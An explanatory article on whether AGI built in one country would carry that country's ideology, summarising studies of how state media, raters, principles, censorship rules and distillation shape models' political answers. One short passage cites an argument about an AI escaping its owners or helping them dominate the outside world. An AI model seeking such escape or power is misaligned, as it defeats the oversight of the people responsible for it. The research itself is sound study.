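# Would AGI built in one country carry that country's ideology?

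## What does it mean to say that an AGI would carry its country's ideology?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A recurring claim is that the first AGI would share the ideology of the country that built it. On this view, an American AGI would favour liberal democracy, a Chinese one would defend the Communist Party, and a Russian one would hold whatever values the Russian state or Russian thinkers had put into it. The usual Russian example is a project that takes its aims from Cosmism, a 19th-century school of thought that calls on humanity to conquer death and settle space. The boldest version of the claim is that the first country to build AGI could make its values dominant worldwide, permanently.

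An ideology is a set of beliefs about how society should be organized and how to achieve that. Nationalist values are narrower and put one nation's people, power or way of life above those of others. A country could pass on to its AGI an ideology that is not nationalist, such as a belief in free markets or universal human rights.

People disagree about what counts as AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with tests that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions because it holds that human thinking is not general. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen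 Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither offered a definition or a test. If Huang is right, the first AGI is an American commercial product, and anyone can start examining its politics today. Under a stricter definition, AGI does not exist yet, and any claim about its ideology is a prediction.

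A modern AI model can pick up political opinions from the examples it learns from, without engineers writing them down as rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, gives the example of a model that has processed enough 19th-century English romantic poetry to recognise new poems in that style and write more of them. A model can also learn a style of political argument through the same procedure.

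In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In post-training, the developer shapes how it answers, using human ratings, written principles or rewards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that earlier gains in capability came mostly from bigger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. This finding is about capability, not values, but it does mean that more of the finished system now comes from a stage in which the developer decides what to reward.

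Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers, or people in general, intend. Those intentions can differ, so a system that faithfully pursued a nationalist government's aims would count as aligned by its developers' standard, while most of humanity might call it a disaster. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can displace it.

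### Where the worry comes from

On September 1, 2017, Vladimir Putin gave a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl to mark the start of the school year, with more than a million schoolchildren expected to watch. According to the Kremlin's transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he opened by telling them that other countries had more people and better technology, and that Russia had to make new advances to keep its sovereignty. At the same event, he said that whoever leads in artificial intelligence "will become the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits him with moving AI from the laboratories to the forefront of international politics.

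*Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reports that Putin also called a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share what it learned, as it shares nuclear technology. People often quote his remark about ruling the world as a threat, without this context. Whether or not it was a threat, the remark is about power and doesn't address what values the winning machine would have.

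Putin expressed that view six years later, at a Moscow conference on November 24, 2023. He complained that many systems from the West "reflect that part of Western ethics" to which Russia objects, along with Western norms of behaviour and public policy. *Vladimir Putin plans AI boost in Russia* (Euronews, 2023) reports his example of a machine that solves a creative task using only English-language data and so treats Russian science, music and literature as if they did not exist. He wanted Russian systems to be based on Russia's "traditional values" and the languages of its peoples. *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (Meduza, 2023) also reports his call for models rooted in the country's "traditional culture". The nationalist businessman Konstantin Malofeyev has since gone further. According to the blog Window on Eurasia (2025), he proposes AI based on the Domostroi, a 16th-century guide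 to running a pious household, and on the works of the philosopher Alexander Dugin. He warns that Russians will otherwise lose their identity because of Western models.

American officials have described their own country's AI in similar terms. The US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center promised solutions "aligned with America's laws and values", and *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) concludes that the ethics in such systems would be American ethics, one interpretation of norms that others interpret differently.

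*Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, observes that countries cannot cooperate on keeping AI "good" until they agree on what the word means. A Western participant might define it as compliance with human rights, but a Chinese one probably would not, so the paper suggests looking for accounts of the social good that do not start from individual rights. It also describes how this disagreement undermines trust. If one country announces that its AGI is safe and will benefit everyone, rivals cannot easily check the claim by technical means, and even an honest benefactor may have a different idea of benefit. The rivals then have reason to stop the project, possibly at any cost. A belief that AGI carries national values could therefore do harm even if it were false. The group acknowledged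 that its members were mostly Western, which is a reason for caution about its account of the Chinese position.

### Whose ideology?

"The nation's ideology" may mean several things that often conflict. It could be state doctrine (the values a government officially promotes), popular culture (what ordinary people in the country believe and write), or the outlook of the few thousand engineers and managers who build the AGI.

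An engineer told to build Russia's state ideology into an AGI would have no finished doctrine to work from. *State Ideology, Science, and Pseudoscience in Russia* describes a search for a new "National Idea" to fill the gap that Soviet ideology left. The search continued in the summer of 2025, when a group under Sergei Karaganov, a foreign-policy expert close to the Kremlin, published another attempt at a coherent ideology, which Stepanov (2025) calls messianic in *‘A God-Bearing People’*. That July, the official Sergei Glazyev presented a plan for Russia and Belarus to develop AI based on traditional values, but he did not explain what those values were, as The Moscow Times noted in *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in Traditional Values* (2025).

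*Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators*, a 2023 opinion article in The Moscow Times, lists an exodus of technical talent among the results of the invasion of Ukraine. People emigrate for many reasons, so this does not prove that the Russian AI community rejects the Kremlin's values, but it gives little reason to think the community shares them.

In the United States, AI builders' outlook is easier to find in print. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that simple moral intuitions eventually lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, and that AI can help the world get there sooner. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that he treats one political order, produced by a particular history, as the endpoint of all moral reasoning. Many Americans would not endorse Amodei's essay, and the US government changes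 from one administration to the next.

China is no more uniform. Duettmann and colleagues criticise Americans for often picturing China as a single actor with a single AI programme, when its many agencies and firms pursue their own agendas. They also cite a 2017 survey in which the researcher Seth Baum tried to find every project in the world that aimed at AGI. He counted 45. Just over half were in the United States, and nearly all the rest were in countries allied to it. The few in China and Russia all had strong ties to Western organisations or to international academia. The field has changed greatly since then, but if researchers train at the same universities and read the same papers, their outlook need not match the ideology of the country where they work.

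### Four versions of the claim

Suppose the Russian government gathered engineers in a closed laboratory and built an AGI before anyone else. This seems unlikely, since the Kremlin set aside about $57 million for AI research in 2024 and the US government had spent fifty times as much in 2022. But if it happened, "the AGI would carry Russia's ideology" could mean four different things about that laboratory.

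The mildest form is absorption, in which a national outlook enters the system through text and staff without anyone ordering it. The engineers pretrain on Russian novels, Soviet textbooks, television transcripts and internet forums, and the people who rate the system's answers reward those that seem sensible to them. The system picks up popular culture and the outlook of the staff, which might include a low opinion of the government. The result might not even be very Russian. If the laboratory runs short of Russian text and adds English, the system also absorbs foreign views, which was Putin's original complaint.

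Instruction means that the state orders certain values and checks for them. A ministry could give the laboratory a list of approved positions and test the model against it. China already has standards of this kind, described in the same Moscow Times article. Developers sample their training text and discard any source in which more than 5% of the samples contain banned content. They also test the model with thousands of sensitive queries to see whether its answers are permissible. The model may refuse no more than 5% of prompts on sensitive topics, so it has to give acceptable answers to most of them. Instruction conveys state doctrine and may have to counteract what the model has absorbed. It also requires a doctrine clear enough to test for, which Glazyev's announcement did not supply.

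Under allegiance, the AI serves one government whatever its own values. A system trained to obey the Kremlin could express Scandinavian social-democratic views in conversation and still plan Russian campaigns. The Moscow Times article raises the possibility that Russia, if it could win China over to a shared framework for AI ethics, might import Chinese models and train on top of them. A model that kept its Chinese manner while obeying Russia would be an exception to any simple rule that values follow the country of origin. Allegiance can also outlast an ideology. If the system obeys whoever holds the presidency, a coup or an election hands it to people who may believe the opposite of what its builders believed.

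Permanence is the claim that nobody, in Russia or outside it, can displace the values any longer. In the example, the government uses its AGI to stop every rival project and then makes sure that no later government can retrain the system. Permanence is an outcome that could accompany any of the other versions. If absorbed values became permanent, the world might live indefinitely under the assumptions of a few hundred engineers while the Kremlin lost control. Meyer mentions in passing that a sudden lead could put enormous power in the hands of either the developer or the AI.

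Evidence for one version of the claim often has no bearing on the others. If a Russian model gives more conservative answers to a questionnaire than an American one, that is evidence of absorption or instruction. It doesn't help predict whom the model would obey, let alone what would happen over the next thousand years.

### What the strongest version needs

Absorption needs only a channel through which values can pass. The claim that the first AGI would give one nation's values lasting power needs much more:

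1. A national project. A state, or companies working for it, builds the first AGI as a national effort.
2. A channel for values. The nation's ideology, in some definite sense of the word, gets into the system or into its chain of command.
3. Survival. Those values persist as the system becomes far more capable than the one its makers trained and tested.
4. A lasting lead. The project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and keeps it.

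The claim fails if any of the four links fails. If each link has a 50% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain has a probability of about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, the probability is about 41%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. The links also affect one another. For example, a government that runs the project directly is better placed to pass on its values than one that only licenses a company.

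There are doubts about the first link. The research group MINT, in *AI in War and by the Military*, reports an argument by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that the "US–China race to AGI" is largely a story that the West promotes, and that it could become self-fulfilling by giving each side an excuse to cut corners. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, found that the race of their day was mainly between companies and universities, but they expected military projects to have an edge later. They argued that an AI that works with its owners has fewer enemies than one that must first escape them, so owners who want power over the outside world, and help their AI to get it, should pull ahead. No experiment backs this argument, and it supports the idea that an AGI would side with its owners more than the idea that it would share their ideology. They also expected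 a system from a defence setting to have distorted values, which may not be those of any nation.

They also calculated that if a thousand teams succeeded at random moments within a single year, the typical gap between the first and the second would be around eight hours. They concede that a thousand serious teams is far too many, but the calculation shows that coming first gives little lasting advantage unless the gap then widens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects it to widen, because each improvement makes the next one easier. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that returns may diminish, so that the gap closes and several AIs of similar power, perhaps from different countries, exist side by side.

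## How do a country's values get into an AI model?

Of the four links, researchers can already study the second, a channel for values, because today's models pick up values at every stage of development. The stages differ in who controls them, whether anyone intends the effect, and whether the effect ends up in the model's weights. Values in the weights remain in every copy of the model, while a rule in the surrounding software stops applying when someone runs the model without that software.

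| Channel | Who controls it | Intended or accidental | In the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Developers select it; governments, publishers and the public produce it | Mostly accidental | Yes |
| Raters | Developers and the firms that recruit for them | Mostly accidental | Yes |
| Written principles | Developers | Intended | Yes, if developers train on them |
| Legal rules and test questions | Governments set the rules; developers apply them | Intended | Yes, if developers retrain the model to pass |
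| Filters and web search | The company that runs the service | Filters intended; search mostly accidental | No |
| Distillation | The new model's developer, who picks the teacher | Often accidental | Yes |

We can compare the channels by asking how each affects a model's answer to the question "What happened in Beijing in June 1989?" On the night of June 3–4, Chinese troops advancing to clear Tiananmen Square fired on pro-democracy demonstrators and bystanders, killing hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. China's censors remove most mentions of the killings, and officials who speak of them defend the crackdown.

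### The text a model learns from

After pretraining alone, a model continues a text much as its sources would. Its English sources on June 1989 in Beijing are mostly newspapers, histories and memoirs that describe a massacre. Its Chinese sources include frank accounts from Taiwan and the diaspora, but also censored websites from the mainland. The same model could therefore give a full answer in English and a vague one in Chinese, without any engineer choosing that result.

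The mix of languages in a model's training data varies with the developer's home market. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives the example of YandexGPT, a Russian model that supports only Russian and English. Russian text probably makes up a larger share of its training data than of the training data for Claude, which supports all the official languages of the United Nations.

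The most thorough work on this channel is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports six linked studies, mostly on China. AI companies do not disclose their training data, so the team compared two sets of official writing with CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, one set contained 530,694 newspaper articles that the team had traced to government scripts, and the other 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party.

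*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* splits every document into runs of five words and scores how closely they overlap with those in the official articles, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions. It counts any document that scores at least 0.2 as a match. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, which is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was far higher for text about leaders and institutions, and reached 24% for documents with keywords about the plenums of the Party's Central Committee.

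*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for Chinese, 0.2%, but counts only pages on state outlets' own websites. It also uses a different collection of text, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, though the copying of state media text onto other sites probably explains much of the gap. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, describes how official phrasing spreads through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text. A developer who blocked every state website would still have much of it in the training data.

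State media matter more in languages with little other text. Li and colleagues found that they supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection, a little over half of that from outlets under state editorial control, and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, but only 1.0% of the Russian pages. In English, state media of every kind made up just 0.19% of pages in 2025, but controlled outlets' share of those state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The most recent increase came mainly from independent public broadcasters asking web crawlers not to collect their pages. Both percentages apply the outlets' 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings newly class the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%. Russia is the second-largest source of English state-media pages, after the United States, so English-only training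 data would still include Russian state media.

Commercial models have probably been exposed to Chinese state text. A 2025 study, summarised by Lantern, a maker of software for evading censorship, found 325 of 326 Chinese government and state-media domains in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The presence of state text in an open collection doesn't prove that commercial models learned from it, but *Memorization Evidence*, one of the web pages that accompany the work of Waight and colleagues, reports a more direct test. The researchers gave commercial models the first half of each of 2,000 distinctive phrases, drawn equally from state media and the general Chinese web, and asked for a continuation. The GPT and Claude models in the original paper completed 3–10% of the state-media phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed the others.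 Newer and larger models have memorised more.

### Whether state media change the answers

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on news that the state had scripted, another on other state-controlled news, and a third on general web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese, where 50% would have meant no change. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team reports asking the model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. Before the extra training, it answered that "China is an autocratic country". Afterwards, it denied this and described Chinese socialism as a form of democracy.

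Part of the shift behind the 80% figure came from the Chinese web as a whole. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that general Chinese text also made the model friendlier to the government, though scripted news did so most. The team also warns that recently added documents influence a model more than others. In an ordinary training run, 6,400 articles would be a tiny part of the material. The experiment shows that official text can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed those of GPT or Claude.

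The effect was stronger in Chinese than in English. It also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese. Taiwan uses traditional characters, so mainland state media could influence the answers people there get, even though Taiwan's own press is free.

Commercial models follow the same pattern. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the result was close to chance. Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their official language. The less free a country's media, the more answers in its language favoured the government compared with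 answers in English. The team has since repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same result, according to Good Authority.

This last finding is a correlation, and post-training could produce a similar correlation. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, a 2026 study of models that handle images as well as text, found that the language of the question mattered about as much as the model's country of origin.

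According to that study, one cannot tell from a difference between languages whether pretraining or post-training caused it. The evidence that values enter through pretraining is strong because the experiment, the memorised phrases and the audits all agree, though none would be enough alone.

Llama, GPT and Claude are American models, but Chinese state media probably influenced all three. This counts against the idea that an AGI takes after its builder's country. Values that enter a model through its training text appear to follow the language of that text more closely than the developer's nationality.

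The team has no evidence that governments were trying to influence models, but that may be changing. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, warns that state-backed outlets now imitate legitimate media and often write mainly to get false claims into AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*).

### The people who rate the answers

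After pretraining, developers pay people to score a model's answers or choose between them. They usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose raters in Chengdu give a frank answer about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989 a low score, because they disagree with it or think it risky to approve, while raters in Chicago give it a high one. The finished model's answer would then depend partly on how many raters the developer had hired in each city.

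Raters often live outside the developer's country. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human ratings, 12.9% of the raters for multilingual material live in China, as do none of the raters for general questions in English, and 19.9% of the coding raters live in India. Developers can also select raters who agree with one another. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that OpenAI did this when training GPT-3, and that the raters it chose had a high agreement rate of 76%. Such selection may leave out people with unusual views, wherever they live.

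In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness. The raters' country made no statistically significant difference on any of the five measures, but gender, politics, ethnicity and age each made a difference on at least one. The team then trained seven models on ratings from contrasting groups, and the models differed. For example, those trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. How the ratings were combined affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. The team did not train separate models on German and American ratings.

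This doesn't show that nationality is irrelevant, because the questions all concerned gender, and the United States and Germany are both rich Western democracies. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that country explained more of the variation in judgements about social norms than age or gender did, for both people and models. A developer could also use ratings from a single country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models tuned to raters from one country at a time, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. A direct test would be to train identical models on ratings from, say, China and the United States, and compare their answers to political questions.

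Another limitation is that raters can only choose among the answers a model offers. If every answer about the June 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square is evasive, even a well-informed rater cannot reward a frank one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and put the same everyday requests to 21 models. People within every country disagreed widely about which answers they preferred. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from one model included none that emphasised tradition, or none that emphasised security. Asking the models for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

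### Principles and legal rules

Developers can also write down the values they want a model to have, which is certainly the most deliberate way they can shape it. In the best-known method, Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of principles, and training favours the answers that comply. Ali and colleagues object that this fixes the norms in advance and bypasses human disagreement. A principle of stating well-documented facts, even when a government disputes them, would favour a frank answer about June 1989, while a principle of putting social stability first would favour silence. Developers could describe either list as ethical.

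Legal rules work in a similar way, except that the developer cannot freely rewrite them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes this kind of instruction from the biases that models absorb from society. A rule against content that threatens state power is too general to use directly, so the developer turns it into test questions like those in China's standards, one of which might be about June 1989. If the model fails by answering frankly, the developer can retrain it, changing its weights, until it refuses or gives an approved reply.

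State doctrine reaches a model through a company's cautious guess about what the state will punish. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) cites research showing that China's censors often tolerate harsh criticism of the government but suppress posts that could bring people together for collective action. A company has less reason to be so selective, because leaving banned content available puts it at risk. In the paper's tests, Chinese models also refused some requests for plain criticism, even though they could tell criticism from organising.

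### Filters and web search

A filter is software, separate from the model, that checks the user's question or the model's answer. It could delete a paragraph about Tiananmen Square without changing the weights that produced it. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight copy and ran it without the filter could read the answer.

Liu and colleagues gave models identical political requests set in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional place. Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China, and open-weight models showed this gap too. This suggests at least part of the restriction on Chinese models is in the weights, although the tests could not separate the two layers.

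Web search gives state media another way to influence a model's answers after training. When Li and colleagues gave models state-media articles to consult on territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards the claims of the country that had published the articles. Articles in English, which governments aim at foreigners, had the strongest effect. According to the think tank FDD (2026), chatbots find such articles easily because state media are free to read, while many prominent Western outlets charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers. This influence doesn't change the model's weights and lasts only as long as the search tool keeps returning the same sources.

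### Learning from a foreign model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it because it is a cheap way to make the student more capable. The student learns to imitate answers that reflect the teacher's pretraining text, raters and principles, so a model built in one country can pick up values from another even if its developer hires no foreign raters.

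A student model can pick up its teacher model's opinions even when the training data has nothing to do with values. In two experiments for *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers first trained teacher models to hold particular opinions, then trained three student models on the teachers' answers to ordinary tasks, such as exam questions and language puzzles. All three students moved towards their teachers' opinions, including on topics that the teachers' opinion training had not covered. This happened with the exam questions even though the opinion training had barely changed which answers the teachers picked. Removing political questions from the training data may therefore not be enough to keep a teacher's politics out of its students.

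*Imprinting* (2026) tested a different trait, a willingness to accept harm for practical ends. Three student models were taught by versions of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, that either avoided harm or accepted it, and all three shifted toward the version that taught them. The effect was weaker with a teacher from the French company Mistral, and it depended on the student. Neither experiment tested national ideology. Both used teachers that researchers had deliberately pushed in one direction, so the effect may well be smaller with an ordinary commercial model.

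It is harder to establish whether Chinese developers have imported American values this way. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that distillation was an important part of training the Chinese model DeepSeek, and that OpenAI, a competitor, alleges ChatGPT was the teacher. The allegation alone does not prove this. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that Chinese models matched American culture better than American models did, whether the questions were in English or Chinese. Distillation could explain that, but so could large amounts of English pretraining text, and the study does not identify the cause.

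Distillation need not weaken a government's control over what a model says about the subjects that government cares about most. A Chinese developer could train a model on an American model's answers, including a frank account of the June 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and then retrain it to refuse that one question. The model would still reason largely like the American one, except on topics forbidden in China.

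## Do models from different countries express different values?

If training text, raters and legal rules pass a country's values on to its models, models from different countries should answer the same questions differently. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, published in January 2026 by Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University and the Public University of Navarre, tests this on 19 models. Six come from the United States, four from China, three from Russia, two from France, and one each from Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The team questioned them in November and December 2024, so the results describe models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now about two years old.

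### How models describe political figures

Buyl and colleagues asked models about public figures rather than bluntly about their own politics, because answers to blunt political questions may change with the wording and few people use chatbots that way. They used a database of Wikipedia biographies to pick 3,991 politicians, activists, soldiers, writers and other public figures born after 1850. Each had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The team questioned each model in all of those languages it supports.

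Buyl and colleagues illustrate their method with Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance in 2013. They first prompted Claude with "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Claude described his career, the leaks, the espionage charges and his asylum in Russia, and said that some people see him as a hero and others as a traitor. The researchers then opened a new conversation, which made models less likely to refuse. They presented the description as something that "someone" had written and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. Claude had to choose one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", and chose "neutral". The researchers converted the labels to scores from 0 to 1.

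To link individuals to ideologies, the team had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and attach whichever of 61 tags fitted, such as support for human rights or hostility to the European Union. Snowden's tags included support for human rights, criticism of the United States and a positive attitude to Russia. The last tag is doubtful, because he went to Russia as a fugitive. The researchers spot-checked the tags but did not validate them systematically. A wrong tag applies equally to every model, so it can't create a difference between two models, but it can lead people to misinterpret a difference.

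The team discarded about 14% of the answers because the model refused or its description did not match the person's Wikipedia summary. Chinese models refuse many political questions, so the study may miss some of the people on whom Chinese and American models differ most.

### The effects of language and country

Each combination of a model and a language has 61 average scores, one per tag. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the few dimensions along which these sets of scores differ most. One dimension, which they describe as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variance. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were towards the conservative end. Google's Gemini was among the most progressive models, while two Arabic-oriented models, Jais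 and Silma, were at the conservative extreme.

A second dimension accounted for 11.3% of the variance. It ran from criticism of China to support for free markets and a world with several centres of power. About a third of the variance fit neither dimension. The names of the dimensions are the researchers' interpretation of which tags rise and fall together.

The language of the question clearly affected the models' answers. Answers in Chinese were more pro-China than those in other languages, which agrees with what Waight and colleagues found for commercial models. Answers in Russian were more critical of the West. Answers in English, French and Spanish closely resembled one another and were more positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups.

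Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that models also differed by their developer's region. Western models gave more positive portraits of people associated with human rights, inclusivity and civic-mindedness. Chinese models favoured figures associated with state stability and economic control, and were more critical of dissidents. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. Russian models were harder to classify, since they portrayed both supporters and critics of the United States more favourably than other regions' models did. These are all differences from an average across regions, so a model that was "more critical" of dissidents may still have described most of them politely.

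The study can't fully separate the effect of country from that of language, because the models don't all support the same languages. The Russian models, for example, answered only in English and Russian. The regional averages therefore partly reflect language.

The same problem affects the study's most striking comparison, between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The people the American models treated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models treated much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison combines the effects of country and language, and these people represent only the 20 largest gaps in each direction among nearly 4,000 people. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects "may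 be relatively small when considered in isolation", though they could still matter because so many people will use these models.

### Differences within one country

Country of origin alone does not determine a model's politics, since American models differ from one another. Buyl and colleagues found that, in English, Gemini was more favourable than the other American models to figures associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Meta's models were closer to Gemini, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's were closer to Grok.

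Chinese models also differed from one another when they answered in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen was warmer than the others towards people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan preferred those associated with economic strategy and central planning. The two were at opposite ends of the Chinese group in how much they supported the United States and Europe against China and Russia. The team suspects this is because Baidu builds for the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well in international rankings. If so, companies under the same government can have different incentives, and the politics of a Chinese AGI might depend on which company built it.

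Teuken's developers designed the German model to reflect European values better than models centred on English do, which may explain why its answers in French and Spanish were outliers at the progressive end. But Teuken also used the label "very negative" unusually often, so its position could partly be a quirk of how it rates text.

### Do models take their own country's side?

A model can share its developers' general outlook without favouring their nation. If models favoured their own nations, American and Chinese models would lean towards opposite sides of the same dispute. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) looked for this pattern in seven open-weight models from the United States, France and China.

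The researchers wrote 79 short accounts of incidents between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was an accident. They filled in the names using 28 pairs of countries and varied which country was the aggressor. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should answer the first question with China and the second with its opponent. The main results use the 31 accounts for which answers usually reversed in this way.

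Bladon and Bent tested each model before and after post-training. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral on China. The table shows the results after post-training for questions in English, with the study's average scores converted into odds.

| Model | Developer's country | Odds after post-training | Direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | 18 to 1 for China | Towards China |
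| Baichuan 2 | China | About even | Towards China |
| GLM 4 | China | About even | Towards China |
| Yi 1.5 | China | 2 to 1 against China | Away from China |
| Llama 3 | United States | 2.6 to 1 against China | Away from China |
| Gemma 4 | United States | 2.7 to 1 against China | Away from China |
| Mistral 7B | France | 16 to 1 against China | Away from China |

Six of the seven models moved in the direction that their developer's home country would suggest. The count alone is weak evidence, because seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce such a pattern. Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side, and Yi, which is also Chinese, moved the other way.

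Moving away from China did not necessarily mean favouring the model's own country. The American models leaned against China least when its opponent was the United States, and more strongly when it was Indonesia, Canada or Australia. The French model, Mistral, sided against France when the questions were in English and slightly in favour of France when they were in French.

Qwen's preference was broad. It was weakest in disputes over technology exports and strongest in disputes over sovereignty, but on average it was no stronger for politically charged incidents than for more routine ones, such as border clashes and espionage. Instructing Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference but did not remove it. Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", over one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland", while Mistral did the reverse. But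 when the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, Qwen's choices were almost evenly balanced, while Gemma's lean against China grew stronger. A model's national preference may therefore change when it gives reasons before answering.

Bladon and Bent conclude that national bias originates in post-training. This seems to conflict with the evidence that state media influence models during pretraining, but the two findings may be compatible. Bladon and Bent concede that a pretrained model could have a preference that their multiple-choice questions don't reveal. They also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, the topics on which they expect Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest. Their result shows that post-training can create or expose a strong national preference, but not that pretraining contributes nothing.

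Other tests from 2026 found some leanings that do not follow a model's origin. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* put four models through five tests. China and Russia generally did worse than Britain, the United States and France, although three of the four models favoured China in a simulated vote. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* examined which language a model favours when sources in different languages contradict one another. It found some evidence that Chinese and Western models favour the main language of their own region, but both groups also tended to favour Chinese and discount Russian.

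*PowerBench* (2026) measured how often models refused requests that would shift power from one party to another. Models refused users from China more often than users from the United States, which put China at a disadvantage. But they also refused more often when the target was from China, which protected it. The net effect favoured the United States for one kind of request and disadvantaged it for two others.

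A model might also favour the user's country, regardless of who built the model. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested this by telling models the user's nationality before asking about international conflicts. This changed the answers considerably, but moved them towards the user's country only slightly more often than away from it. The net shift was statistically significant for only one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B.

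### Whose lives a model ranks higher

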